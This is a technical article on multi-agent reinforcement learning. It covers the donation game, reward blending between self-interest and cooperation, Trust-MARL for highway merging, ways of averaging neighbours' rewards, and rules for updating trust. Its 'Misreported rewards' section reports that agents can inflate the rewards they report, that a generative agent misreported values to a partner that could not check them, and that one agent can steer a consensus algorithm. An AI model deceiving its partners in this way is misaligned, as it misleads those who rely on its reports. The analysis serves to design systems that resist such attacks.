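# Trust-weighted blending of self-interested and cooperative rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

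## The conflict between individual and group reward, and the blended reward

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in the same environment, so each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Usually each agent learns only from its own reward. In many situations this leaves all of them worse off than they need to be, so researchers have tried mixing some of the other agents' rewards into the reward each agent learns from. Trust-weighted blending is a version of this idea in which the others' share of the mixture rises and falls with a running estimate of how cooperatively they behave.

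### Agents, rewards and Markov games

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a simulated car or a player in a board game. Its policy assigns a probability to each available action based on what it observes. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the agent learns by adjusting its policy to make actions with good results more probable. Agent i's self-interested reward, r_i, is the reward it gets from the environment for its own results.

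Agents learn to maximise a sum of rewards over time, in which later rewards count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away counts for about 0.36 times as much as the same reward now.

The usual model for several learners is the Markov game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a separate reward function for each agent. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' current actions. Agents often see only part of the state, as a driver sees only the nearest vehicles. The smallest Markov game, with one state and one round, is enough to show the conflict between individual and group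 reward.

### A donation game with cost 1 and benefit 3

Two agents each decide whether to help the other. Helping lowers the helper's reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. If both help, each gets a reward of 2. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one helps, the helper gets −1 and the partner gets 3.

Game theorists call this a donation game, a simple case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, average reward translates directly into a rate of cooperation, a property that *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) also uses. Here the average reward per agent is twice the share of decisions to help, so a population averaging 1.2 is helping 60% of the time.

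The donation game is a social dilemma, meaning that each agent gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give a strict definition with three conditions, all of which the game above meets. First, the group's total reward must rise whenever an agent switches to cooperation, whatever the others do (here it rises by 2). Second, the agent that switches must lose reward (here it loses 1). Third, every agent must prefer universal cooperation to universal defection (here 2 against 0). In their two-player example, an agent either receives 1 by defecting or gives its partner 3 by cooperating, which is the same game with 1 added to every payoff.

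In this game, defecting means not helping. Free-riding means benefiting from others' cooperation without sharing the burden, as a defector does when it collects 3 from a helper. Two defectors are not free-riding, because neither helps the other. The distinction matters more in larger groups, where one agent can benefit from the efforts of many. Willis and colleagues mention file-sharing users who download and never upload.

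### What goes wrong with purely selfish and purely collective rewards

Suppose each agent learns independently, maximising its own reward r_i and treating the other agent as part of the environment. If the partner helps with probability q, helping earns 3q − 1 on average and defecting earns 3q, so defecting is better by 1 at every value of q. A learner that follows the gradient of its own reward therefore lowers its probability of helping at each update until it reaches zero. The partner loses 3 each time the agent defects instead of helping, but r_i does not include that loss.

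*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) obtains the same result for Q-learning, a method in which the agent keeps an estimated value for each action and mostly picks the highest. In the one-shot donation game, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each agent's action is the best response to the other's. Agents with very optimistic starting estimates can still go on helping if they explore too little. For a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, that means choosing at random less than about 42% of the time. Defection would give these agents a higher reward, but they haven't tried it enough to learn this.

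When agents remember the previous round, a policy can answer defection with defection, so self-interest may favour helping. Geng and colleagues show that one such policy, which repeats its last action after a good result and changes it after a bad one, is stable if γ exceeds c/(b − c), where c is the cost of helping and b the benefit. This threshold is 1/2 for the donation game here, and their simulated learners did find the policy. However, in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained independent agents with a memory of one round on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and the agents ended in mutual defection with a reward of 0. This happened even though the payoffs amount to a donation game with a benefit of 1.2 and a cost of 0.2, a ratio of 6 compared with 3 in the game here.

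The outcome can even depend on a training detail unrelated to the game. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) simulated 2,500 selfish learners who all played one another repeatedly. When every agent had the same learning rate, the population converged to unconditional defection. When the learning rates varied around the same average, it settled on a forgiving form of reciprocity with nearly the best possible group payoff. So independent learners are certain to defect in the one-shot game, given enough exploration, and often but not necessarily defect in the repeated game.

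One remedy is to train every agent on the team total. This gives each agent a reason to help, because helping raises the total by 2 in the donation game. But as the group grows, it becomes harder for an agent to learn how its own decision affects the total. Suppose each of twenty agents decides whether to help one other, and each helps at random half the time. An agent's own decision changes the total by 2, while the decisions of the other nineteen make it fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 4.4. With a hundred agents, the standard deviation is about 10. The agent can still learn the effect of its decision, but it needs many more samples. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

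*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes two problems with learning from a shared team reward. An agent may receive spurious rewards, which come from teammates' actions that it could not see. It may also become "lazy". In the paper's example, two footballers learn from the number of goals their team scores, and one is already the better shot. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) calls the trade-off between individual and team rewards a "reward dilemma". Individual rewards let agents learn faster, particularly when there are many of them, but can lead to poor joint behaviour. A team reward secures cooperation but adds noise that grows with the size of the team.

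### The blended reward

A blend sits between the two. Each agent i has a neighbourhood, the set of other agents whose rewards it takes into account, usually those within a given distance. The cooperative reward C_i is an average of the neighbours' self-interested rewards. The blended reward, which replaces r_i as the quantity the agent learns to maximise, is

R_i = (1 − λ_i) r_i + λ_i C_i

The cooperation weight λ_i is the share of the blend that comes from the neighbours, from 0 to 1. With only two agents, C_i is just the partner's reward r_j, and the donation game looks like this to agent i:

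| Agent i | Agent j | r_i | r_j | R_i at λ_i = 0 | R_i at λ_i = 0.5 | R_i at λ_i = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| helps | helps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| helps | defects | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| defects | helps | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| defects | defects | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Helping changes R_i by 4λ_i − 1 whatever the partner does, so it raises R_i only when λ_i is above 1/4. At λ_i = 0, the agent is selfish and helping lowers R_i by 1, as before. At 0.5, R_i weights the agent's and its partner's rewards equally, and helping raises it by 1. At 1, R_i includes only the partner's reward, and helping raises it by 3.

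A weight of 0.5 is equivalent to a team reward only when there are two agents. Because C_i is an average, an agent with four neighbours and λ_i = 0.5 gives its own reward as much weight as its neighbours' four rewards combined. To weight all five rewards equally, it would need λ_i = 0.8.

Putting more weight on others can also make the group worse off. An agent at λ_i = 1 would give up 5 of its own reward to give its partner 3, because its own reward does not count in its blended reward, and the pair's total would fall by 2. At 0.5 it would refuse. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, make this point about two-agent blends: up to a weight of 0.5, an agent gives up some of its own reward only when doing so raises the sum of the two rewards, but this is not guaranteed at higher weights.

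### Why trust might set the weight

The simplest design sets λ_i before training and keeps it constant. If an agent with λ_i = 0.5 plays the donation game with a selfish partner, the agent helps and the partner defects. After a hundred rounds, the agent has lost 100 and the partner has gained 300. More training does not correct this because, as the table shows, the agent's blended reward is 1 per round if it helps and 0 if it stops. Setting λ_i = 0 for every agent prevents exploitation, but both agents then earn 0 per round when they could have earned 2.

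The first problem is more serious in some games than in others. Peysakhovich and Lerer studied the Stag Hunt, in which hunting together gives the highest reward and hunting alone the lowest. They proved that in the two-player game, one sufficiently prosocial agent is enough to lead both players to hunt together, because a selfish player's best response to a partner who hunts is to hunt too. In the donation game, the best response to a partner who helps is to defect, so a single prosocial agent attracts free-riding. Results from the Stag Hunt are therefore weak evidence about dilemmas like the donation game.

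Trust is meant to give an agent the benefit of a high cooperation weight without leaving it open to exploitation. The trust T_ij is a number from 0 to 1, agent i's running estimate of how cooperatively agent j behaves towards it. If the partner helps, trust rises and increases the cooperation weight, which makes helping in return worthwhile. If the partner keeps defecting, trust falls and the weight goes to zero, so the agent goes back to learning from its own reward and has no reason to keep helping. The agents need some trust to start with, because two agents that both begin with a weight of zero will rarely give each other a reason to raise it.

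### From prosocial rewards to Trust-MARL

Peysakhovich and Lerer already used the two-agent formula, with a fixed weight of either 0 or 0.5 in their experiments. Other work draws on social value orientation, a concept from social psychology that describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themself and others. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) turned this into a target angle between own and others' reward, with an extra reward term that depends on how far the agent is from the target. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a simpler form, own reward times cos θ plus the others' average times sin θ, which at 45 degrees is the λ = 0.5 blend up to a constant factor. For traffic-like simulations, *Learning to Simulate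 Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* (2021) applied such an angle to a changing set of nearby agents and adjusted it during training. In reward sharing, agents give part of their reward to others. Willis and colleagues fix the share in advance, whereas Kong and colleagues make it depend on how friendly the recipient's behaviour appears, which is close to trust. Trust can also work without other agents' rewards. In *In Trust We Survive* (2026), each agent updates its trust from its own reward and local signals, and that trust regulates how far it cooperates.

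*Trust-MARL* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest published example of a blend set by trust. It was designed for automated vehicles merging onto a highway among human drivers. Each vehicle's self-interested reward consists of penalties for following too closely, accelerating jerkily and straying from the desired speed. Its cooperative reward is an average of nearby vehicles' self-interested rewards, with more weight on the vehicles it trusts. The cooperation weight is zero up to a trust threshold τ and rises to 1 at full trust. The controller also contains a separate game-theoretic module for lane changes, so it is hard to attribute its performance to the blend alone. Most of the controlled evidence on blending comes from the older designs, whose weights are fixed or learned without a trust estimate.

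### Changing what an agent wants, or paying it

Reward sharing and reward blending can have the same formula. If two agents each give the other a quarter of their rewards, each receives three quarters of its own reward and one quarter of the other's, which is the blended reward at λ = 0.25. But sharing transfers actual reward from one agent to another, leaving the total unchanged, while blending changes only the signal from which an agent learns. When a vehicle blends its neighbours' rewards into its own, the blending alone does not make them faster or safer.

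Blending rewards and transferring them have different effects when only one agent does so. If agent i alone adopts λ_i = 0.5, it helps while its selfish partner, agent j, defects, and they end with −1 and 3. Suppose instead that agent i stays selfish but commits to giving agent j half of whatever it earns. Helping now lowers agent j's reward by 1 but returns half of agent i's 3, so agent j helps. Agent i has no reason to help in return, so it earns 3 and gives away 1.5, and they end with 1.5 and 0.5. Agent i does better with the transfer because it changes agent j's behaviour, while the blend changes only agent i's own. This is why Willis and colleagues argue that giving reward away can leave the giver with a net gain.

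The scheme of Kong and colleagues is a form of payment, since an agent gives part of its own reward to another that it judges friendly, and the recipient then has a stake in the giver's success. Trust-MARL changes only the reward that the trusting vehicle learns from. Both need some form of access to other agents' rewards, and Kong and colleagues doubt that this is realistic for blending when the agents are strangers with different interests. Willis and colleagues add that self-interested agents may have no good reason to adopt altruistic rewards. That objection matters little for a manufacturer that trains a whole fleet and can choose every vehicle's reward. Agents with separate owners are more likely to need payments, along with a common currency and a way to enforce the agreement.

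## Whose rewards enter the cooperative term, and how they are averaged

The cooperative reward C_i depends on which agents count as neighbours, how agent i finds out their rewards, and how it combines them into one number. Published designs differ on all three, so the same cooperation weight λ_i can make an agent give up a lot of its own reward for others in one design and almost none in another.

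### Choosing the neighbours

The simplest rule is a distance limit. *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization* includes the rewards of every agent within a fixed radius. Pan and colleagues use a radius of 100 m, the distance over which their automated vehicles exchange information.

The weight on other agents' rewards can also shrink with distance instead of dropping to zero at a limit. In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019), each set of traffic lights is an agent, and a spatial discount factor reduces the weight of more distant agents' rewards. At a factor of 0.5, the next junction's reward counts half and the one after that a quarter. A factor of 0 makes every agent selfish, and a factor of 1 gives them all the same total reward. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control*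 (2020) applies the same idea to networks in general.

Distance is only a rough guide to which agents a decision affects. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *GRA*, include agent j among agent i's neighbours only if agent i's policy can change agent j's reward. In their example of warehouses that ship stock to one another, warehouse 3 can see the stock of warehouse 1, so decisions at warehouse 1 change what warehouse 3 does, and warehouse 3's shipments then affect warehouse 4. Tang and colleagues trace all such chains and ignore every agent outside them. They prove that when agent i changes its policy, the total reward of the agents they keep changes by exactly as much as the total for the whole system, so ignoring the other agents removes only noise.

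On a highway, though, each driver reacts to the car ahead, so one car can affect the whole queue behind it. The method would therefore exclude few of the vehicles behind, and a designer would probably still need a distance limit.

### Four ways to combine the rewards

Suppose vehicle i has three neighbours. The nearest, A, is doing well, and the farthest, C, is doing badly.

| Neighbour | Reward r_j | Distance | Trust T_ij |
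|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 10 m | 0.8 |
| B | −4 | 20 m | 0.6 |
| C | −12 | 40 m | 0.2 |

The plain average of the three rewards is −6 and their sum is −18. Valiente, Razzaghpour and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction-aware and Reinforcement Learning based Altruistic Cooperative Driving*, use a distance-weighted sum, which divides each neighbour's reward by its distance raised to an adjustable power. With a power of 1, this gives −2/10 − 4/20 − 12/40 = −0.7. Pan and colleagues use a trust-weighted average:

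C_i = Σ_j T_ij r_j / Σ_j T_ij

Here it equals (0.8 × −2 + 0.6 × −4 + 0.2 × −12) / 1.6 = −4.

Learning depends less on the value of C_i than on how much C_i changes with vehicle i's actions. Suppose vehicle i can brake to make room for one neighbour, which raises that neighbour's reward by 2.

| Form of C_i | Value | Rise if A gains 2 | Rise if C gains 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −6 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
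| Sum | −18 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance-weighted sum | −0.7 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Trust-weighted average | −4 | 1 | 0.25 |

If braking lowers vehicle i's own reward by 0.5 and λ_i is 0.5, braking increases its blended reward only when C_i rises by more than 0.5. Vehicle i would therefore brake for either neighbour under the plain average or the sum, only for A under the trust-weighted average, and for neither under the distance-weighted sum.

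The distance-weighted sum has so little effect here partly because the distances are in metres. In units of ten metres, every weight would be ten times larger, and braking for A would yield a higher reward than not braking. Dividing by the sum of the weights would remove this dependence on the unit.

Summing neighbours' rewards also makes an agent more altruistic as it gains neighbours. With n neighbours, a sum at λ_i = 0.5 favours the same actions as a plain average at λ_i = n/(n + 1), which is 0.75 for three neighbours and 0.91 for ten. A sum is appropriate if the goal is to maximise the total reward of everyone nearby. Under an average, each neighbour's reward has less weight when there are more neighbours.

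*Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020) includes a variant in which each junction counts its own reward k times and averages it with its neighbours' rewards. The candidate values of k run from 0 to 1000, so for a junction with four neighbours, the neighbours' total weight in the average ranges from 1 down to 0.004. These weights are fixed and do not depend on trust.

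### What trust does inside the average

Because the trust-weighted average divides by total trust, only the ratios between trust values affect it. If vehicle i trusted its neighbours a tenth as much, at 0.08, 0.06 and 0.02, C_i would still be −4. If it trusts them all equally, however little, C_i is the plain average of their rewards. With a single neighbour, trust cancels out, since T_ij r_j / T_ij = r_j. Trust inside the average therefore sets only the neighbours' relative weights, and λ_i must set the overall amount of altruism. Dividing by the number of neighbours instead would let low trust shrink C_i too, but distrust would then count twice, once in C_i and once in λ_i.

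If all trust is zero, the formula becomes 0/0 and C_i is undefined. The same happens when a vehicle has no neighbours, which is probably more common. In the lightest traffic that Pan and colleagues simulate, 300 vehicles enter per hour. At the desired speed of 30 m/s, there would be fewer than three vehicles per kilometre, so a vehicle would have about half a neighbour on average within 100 m ahead or behind. Many vehicles would have no neighbours or just one, although slower traffic near the merge would bring vehicles closer together and give them more neighbours.

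The program therefore needs a fallback. The safer choice is to set λ_i to 0, so that the vehicle learns only from its own reward. Every reward in this design is a penalty, so setting C_i to 0 instead would give it the best possible value. A vehicle with a positive λ_i could then improve its blended reward by staying away from others.

A similar problem can arise whenever a neighbour leaves. If C drops out of range in the example, the trust-weighted average rises from −4 to about −2.9, although no vehicle is better off. That rise of 1.1 is more than four times what vehicle i gets for making room for C. A learner could therefore find that pulling away from a struggling neighbour earns more reward than helping it.

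### How agents get to know each other's rewards

When agents train in a simulator, the simulator can supply every agent's reward. Once trained, they can act on their own observations without rewards. Access to other agents' rewards becomes a problem when agents keep learning after deployment or when separate owners train them.

Vehicles could broadcast their rewards, or broadcast their movements and let others calculate the rewards. The vehicles that Pan and colleagues simulate exchange state information ten times a second. A vehicle could easily calculate a neighbour's speed penalty from this information, but the penalty for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, would be harder to calculate. If each speed reading has a random error of about 0.1 m/s, calculating jerk from three successive readings gives an error of about 24 m/s³, far more than the average jerk of 0.8 to 1.5 m/s³ in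 their densest simulated traffic with every vehicle automated. It would be better for each vehicle to measure and broadcast its own jerk.

Human drivers have no reward function to broadcast. Pan and colleagues include them among the neighbours but do not explain how a vehicle obtains their rewards. Valiente and colleagues calculate a reward for every neighbour, human or automated, from crashes, speed and distance travelled. Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) assume in a related chapter, *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles*, that vehicles cannot share their rewards. They also give human and automated neighbours separate weights, because automated vehicles with the same training will reciprocate but human drivers may not.

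A calculated reward is the designer's guess at what a driver wants. If the formula assumes everyone wants to drive at 30 m/s, a driver who is happy at 25 m/s gets a constant penalty of 5, and automated vehicles may learn to fix a problem the driver does not have. Simulations can hide this error when the simulated drivers want the same speed the formula assumes. In Trust-MARL, the simulated human drivers have a desired speed of exactly 30 m/s.

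### Misreported rewards

If agents report their own rewards, they may have a reason to lie. An agent can influence vehicle i by exaggerating the differences between its rewards. If C multiplies its reported rewards by five, its gain of 2 is reported as 10, and the trust-weighted average rises by 1.25 instead of 0.25. Vehicle i then brakes for C, although it trusts C the least. Capping reports to a plausible range would limit this effect. Adding a constant to every report has little effect, because it does not change which of vehicle i's actions is best.

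Trust offers little protection against false reward reports in Trust-MARL, because it depends on how a neighbour drives and not on whether its reports are true. A vehicle could exaggerate every reward it reports and still keep its neighbours' trust by driving considerately. Pan and colleagues leave deceptive agents to future work.

Experiments on related systems suggest that the risk is real. In *PIMbot* (2023), robots send one another incentive rewards but do not check the ones they receive, so a dishonest robot can send a reward large enough to outweigh the rest of the recipient's reward. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent knew the values of several targets and reported on them to a partner that could not verify the reports. Each agent was rewarded for both joint performance and individual advantage, much as in a blend, and the informed agent misreported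 values.

Keeping rewards private does not solve the problem either. *Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Networked Agents* (2018) considers agents that each observe only their own reward and communicate over a network. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) studied an algorithm for this setting in which agents estimate the team's average reward and repeatedly average their estimates with their neighbours'. They proved that a single agent that ignores everyone else's estimates can make all the others maximise its own objective, because the others keep moving towards its estimates. Their proof covers a team that weights all its members equally rather than by trust.

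### Putting rewards on the same scale

Even honest rewards can produce a lopsided average if their parts have different scales. Trust-MARL adds up its three penalties with a weight of 1 each:

- −1 if the gap to the vehicle ahead is under 4 m, and 0 otherwise
- minus the size of the jerk, in m/s³
- minus the difference between its speed and 30 m/s, in m/s

A vehicle entering at the ramp's advisory speed of 22.2 m/s has a speed penalty of 7.8, while one driving 3 m behind another car has a headway penalty of only 1. Leaving jerk aside, a vehicle that must slow from 30 to 28 m/s to keep a 4 m gap gets a higher reward by letting the gap close. The reward has no separate term for collisions.

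Averaging carries this imbalance into C_i. Helping a neighbour on the ramp reach 30 m/s raises that neighbour's reward by 7.8, while helping another out of a dangerously small gap raises its reward by 1. A vehicle that trusts both equally will learn mainly to help others keep up their speed. In km/h, the same speed shortfall would give a penalty of 28. Dividing the shortfall by the desired speed would reduce the penalty to 0.26, making the headway penalty the larger one. Valiente and colleagues normalise each traffic measure before weighting it, so the trade-off depends on the weights they choose, not on the units.

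### A bonus for cooperation in place of a share in earnings

The cooperative term can be based on the number of cooperators around an agent instead of its neighbours' rewards. *MAPPO-LCR* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a bonus, with a fixed weight and no trust estimate. Its 40,000 agents sit on a grid. Each agent forms a group with its four neighbours and also belongs to each neighbour's group, so it plays in five groups at once. A cooperator contributes 1 to each group's pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor m and divides it equally among the five members, whether or not they contributed.

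Each contribution returns m/5 to the agent that made it, so cooperating in all five groups changes its own reward by m − 5. A selfish agent should therefore defect whenever m is below 5. The bonus is 0.75 for each cooperator in the agent's own group, including the agent itself, so cooperating earns it an extra 0.75, which lowers the break-even point to m = 4.25.

The results were close to this calculation. Without the bonus, all 50 runs at each setting ended in full defection when m was below 5 and in full cooperation when m was above 5. With the bonus, every run ended in full defection up to m = 4.3, and full cooperation began at 4.4. The shift occurs because the count includes the agent itself. Its neighbours' cooperation in a given round adds the same bonus whether or not the agent cooperates, so the bonus works mainly by subsidising the agent's own cooperation.

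Giving an agent a share of its neighbours' average earnings could move the threshold by a similar amount. Each neighbour belongs to two of the agent's five groups, so cooperating raises that average by 2m/5. With λ_i = 0.25, cooperating would be the better choice once m exceeded about 4.4. But if the pots stopped paying out, contributing would no longer benefit the neighbours, so the share would give the agent no reason to contribute, while the bonus would still be 0.75.

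With the bonus, agents need to observe only their neighbours' actions, not their rewards, but the designer has to define which actions are cooperative. This is easy in a game with two actions but harder on a highway, where braking may help one vehicle and delay another.

The size of the improvement also depends on the learning method. Yang and colleagues tested agents that received no bonus and tended to copy better-off neighbours. These agents reached about 76% cooperation at m = 4.4. Some cooperated from m = 3.7, a value at which all the agents trained with the bonus defected.

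A reward formula can mix individual and "team" terms without including any share of others' earnings. In the same game, *TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mixes each agent's individual reward with a "team" reward, using a weight that adapts to the ratio between the two rather than to trust. A defector's team reward is always zero. Suppose m is 4.4 and everyone cooperates. If one agent then defects, its team reward falls from 3.4 to 0, while its neighbours' average earnings fall only from 17 to about 15.2.

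## How an agent estimates trust in its neighbours

In a trust-weighted blend, both the cooperative reward C_i and the cooperation weight λ_i depend on how well agent i can estimate neighbour j's behaviour from limited observations. Most methods start with a default trust value and revise it after each act.

### Updating trust after each act

Pan and colleagues use an exponentially weighted average:

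T_ij(t+1) = (1 − α) T_ij(t) + α δ

Here δ is 1 if neighbour j's latest act helped agent i reach its goal, and 0 otherwise. The smoothing factor α is the weight given to this latest act in the new estimate. In Trust-MARL, α is 0.6 and trust starts at 0.5. One helpful act raises trust to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8, and one unhelpful act lowers it to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. At α = 0.1, the same acts would move it only to 0.55 or 0.45.

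| Neighbour j's acts so far | Trust at α = 0.6 | Trust at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| helpful | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| helpful, helpful | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| helpful, helpful, unhelpful | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| helpful, helpful, unhelpful, helpful | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Each new act multiplies the influence of all earlier ones by 1 − α. At α = 0.6, the last three acts account for 94% of the estimate. At α = 0.1, it takes the last 22 acts to reach 90%.

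With Trust-MARL's values, a single unhelpful act leaves trust in a neighbour at 0.4 or below, even if it was 1 before. The trust threshold τ is 0.4, and at that level the cooperation weight is zero. A single helpful act leaves trust at 0.6 or above, however badly the neighbour behaved before. The neighbour's latest act therefore determines whether trust is above the threshold, and earlier acts only affect how far above or below it is.

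Such a short memory makes trust sensitive to chance. If a neighbour helps 80% of the time at random, trust averages 0.8 in the long run at either value of α, but its standard deviation is 0.26 at α = 0.6 and only 0.09 at α = 0.1. Trust is below the threshold a fifth of the time at α = 0.6 and almost never at α = 0.1. However, trust responds more slowly to a real change when the memory is longer. If a fully trusted neighbour stops helping, trust falls to the threshold after one act at α = 0.6 and after nine at α = 0.1.

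The best value of α depends on how many acts an agent observes before the neighbour leaves. If one vehicle drives at 30 m/s and another at 22.2 m/s, they stay within 100 m of each other for at most 26 seconds. Pan and colleagues update trust after each "interaction", which could mean each of the ten messages that vehicles exchange per second or a whole merging manoeuvre. If trust is updated after every message, α = 0.6 makes it reflect mostly the neighbour's behaviour over about the last 0.3 seconds. With one update per manoeuvre, α = 0.1 would leave trust at 0.45 after an unhelpful act, which is still above the threshold, so trust would hardly affect how the vehicle treats its neighbours.

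### Deciding whether an act was cooperative

Finding δ is the difficult part. Pan and colleagues define a cooperative act as one that contributes to agent i achieving its goal, but they give no test for whether an act does so. On a highway, the agent needs to compare how it fared with how it would have fared if neighbour j had done something else, such as keeping its speed.

Agent i could use a traffic model to judge whether a neighbour helped it, but the model may be wrong. It could instead check whether its reward r_i went up, but r_i depends on every vehicle nearby. When a queue forms, everyone slows down, so agent i would mark all its neighbours as unhelpful. Trust would then collapse in congestion, when making room for others matters most.

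Even a perfect measure of an act's effect would not reveal the intention behind it, although Pan and colleagues describe trust as a belief about cooperative intention. A driver who speeds up to reach an exit may open a gap by accident. Another may brake to let a car in, but a third car may take the space. In Trust-MARL's simulations, the human drivers follow a formula that adjusts their speed only to the vehicle ahead, so they never slow down to let someone in from the ramp. Their lane-changing rule does give the effect on following vehicles a weight of 0.2, but most of the help an automated vehicle gets from them is probably due to where they happen to be.

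The definition also ignores help to third parties. Suppose neighbour j brakes to let another vehicle merge, and agent i, driving behind, has to brake as well. Agent i records δ = 0 and trusts j less, although j helped the merging vehicle. Judging j's actions by their effect on all nearby vehicles would avoid this, but agent i would then need those vehicles' rewards to calculate trust.

Finally, δ is 0 for every act that does not help, including acts that have no effect on agent i. Trust in a car two lanes away would fall from 0.5 to 0.03 after three such observations at α = 0.6. Agent i could skip the update when an act does not affect it. Its trust in the car would then stay at 0.5, which is above the threshold, so the starting value would determine how agent i treats strangers.

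### Adding up the evidence and asking others

Another way to deal with noisy observations is to keep all of them. Akgün, Gil and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems*, consider agents that exchange messages, some of them malicious. With each message from neighbour j, agent i gets a noisy score x_ij between 0 and 1 for j's trustworthiness. It adds up all the scores so far, each measured from one half:

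S_ij(t) = Σ_k (x_ij(k) − 1/2)

Agent i trusts j as long as S_ij is not negative. Akgün and colleagues assume that scores average above one half for honest agents and below one half for malicious ones, and that the errors are independent. Under these assumptions, with probability 1 there comes a time after which every honest agent correctly classifies all the neighbours it observes.

The result assumes that each neighbour stays either honest or malicious permanently. If an honest neighbour's scores average 0.8, a hundred of them give a sum of 30 after subtracting one half from each. If the neighbour then turns malicious and its scores average 0.2, agent i needs about another hundred scores before it withdraws its trust. An exponential average with α = 0.1 would fall below one half after about seven scores. The result also assumes independent errors, which is a strong assumption for traffic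 because one queue can make every neighbour look unhelpful at the same time.

Agent i judges agents it cannot observe by averaging the opinions of the neighbours it trusts. Akgün and colleagues prove that these second-hand opinions also become correct if the honest agents can all reach one another through honest agents and each malicious agent has at least one honest observer. Malicious agents can spread false opinions at first, but their influence fades once their neighbours stop trusting them.

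Vehicles could use the same method to judge neighbours whose actions do not affect them, but it would work less well. A driver may help one vehicle while delaying another, so two honest observers can disagree and both be right. In this work, trust only determines whose messages an agent uses, and there is no reward blend.

### Trust that falls faster than it rises

The exponential average gives helpful and unhelpful acts the same weight. Pant and Yu (2025), in *Trust Dynamics in Strategic Coopetition*, instead make trust fall faster than it rises. They model organisations that cooperate and compete at the same time, and they replace the yes-or-no δ with a graded signal:

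s = tanh(a_j − b_j)

Here a_j is how much partner j contributes and b_j is a baseline, the contribution that agent i expects. The function tanh turns any difference into a number between −1 and 1. Trust then changes as follows:

- If s is positive, trust rises by 0.1 × s × (1 − T_ij) × (1 − D_ij).
- If s is negative, trust falls by 0.3 × |s| × T_ij, or by up to 1.5 times as much if agent i depends heavily on j.

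D_ij is reputation damage, a slower record of past violations that runs from 0 to 1. Each violation adds 0.6 × |s| × (1 − D_ij) to it, and 3% of it fades each period.

Without damage or dependence, and with signals at full strength, this is the exponential average with α = 0.1 for cooperative acts and α = 0.3 for violations. From 0.5, a cooperative act raises trust to 0.55 and a violation lowers it to 0.35. The drop is three times the rise only at this midpoint. At 0.9, a violation lowers trust by 0.27 and a cooperative act raises it by 0.01, while at 0.2 the rise of 0.08 is larger than the drop of 0.06.

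An act exactly at the baseline leaves trust unchanged, so neutral behaviour is not treated as hostile. The designer has to choose the baseline, and Pant and Yu suggest taking it from contracts, norms or past behaviour. If it follows a partner's own past average, a consistently generous partner stops earning trust, while a stingy one can earn it with small improvements. The signal also depends on the unit used to measure contributions. A shortfall of 1.5 gives a signal of about −0.9, so if contributions run into the tens, almost any shortfall counts as a complete violation.

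The evidence for the 3:1 ratio comes from psychological research, cited by Pant and Yu, on how much more easily people lose trust than gain it. Their own simulations add no further evidence. The median ratio of 3.0 that they report across 78,125 parameter settings is just one chosen rate divided by the other. They also simulated the history of the Renault–Nissan alliance and scored the result 49 out of 60 on their own scheme, but they had no measurements of trust to compare it with.

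Reputation damage slows the recovery of trust. After one full violation, D_ij is 0.6, so trust rises at 40% of its normal speed, and the damage takes about 23 periods to halve. Trust can still approach 1, because the formula only slows its rise, although Pant and Yu call this effect a "trust ceiling". In their simulations of a severe violation followed by 35 cooperative periods, trust in the median setting ended 11% above its level before the violation.

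Pant and Yu assume that agents observe each other perfectly, and list this as a limitation of their model. Misreadings do more harm here than in the symmetric rule. The table gives agent i's long-run average trust in a partner that always cooperates, when i sometimes mistakes cooperation for a violation. It assumes full-strength signals and leaves out reputation damage and dependence.

| Share of acts misread | Symmetric rule | Falls at 0.3, rises at 0.1 |
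|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.57 |

Reputation damage makes this worse. When 10% of observations are misread, D_ij averages about 0.67, and average trust in the faithful partner falls just below 0.5. Collecting more observations does not help, because the error is a bias. An agent using this rule needs either very reliable observations or a correction for its error rate.

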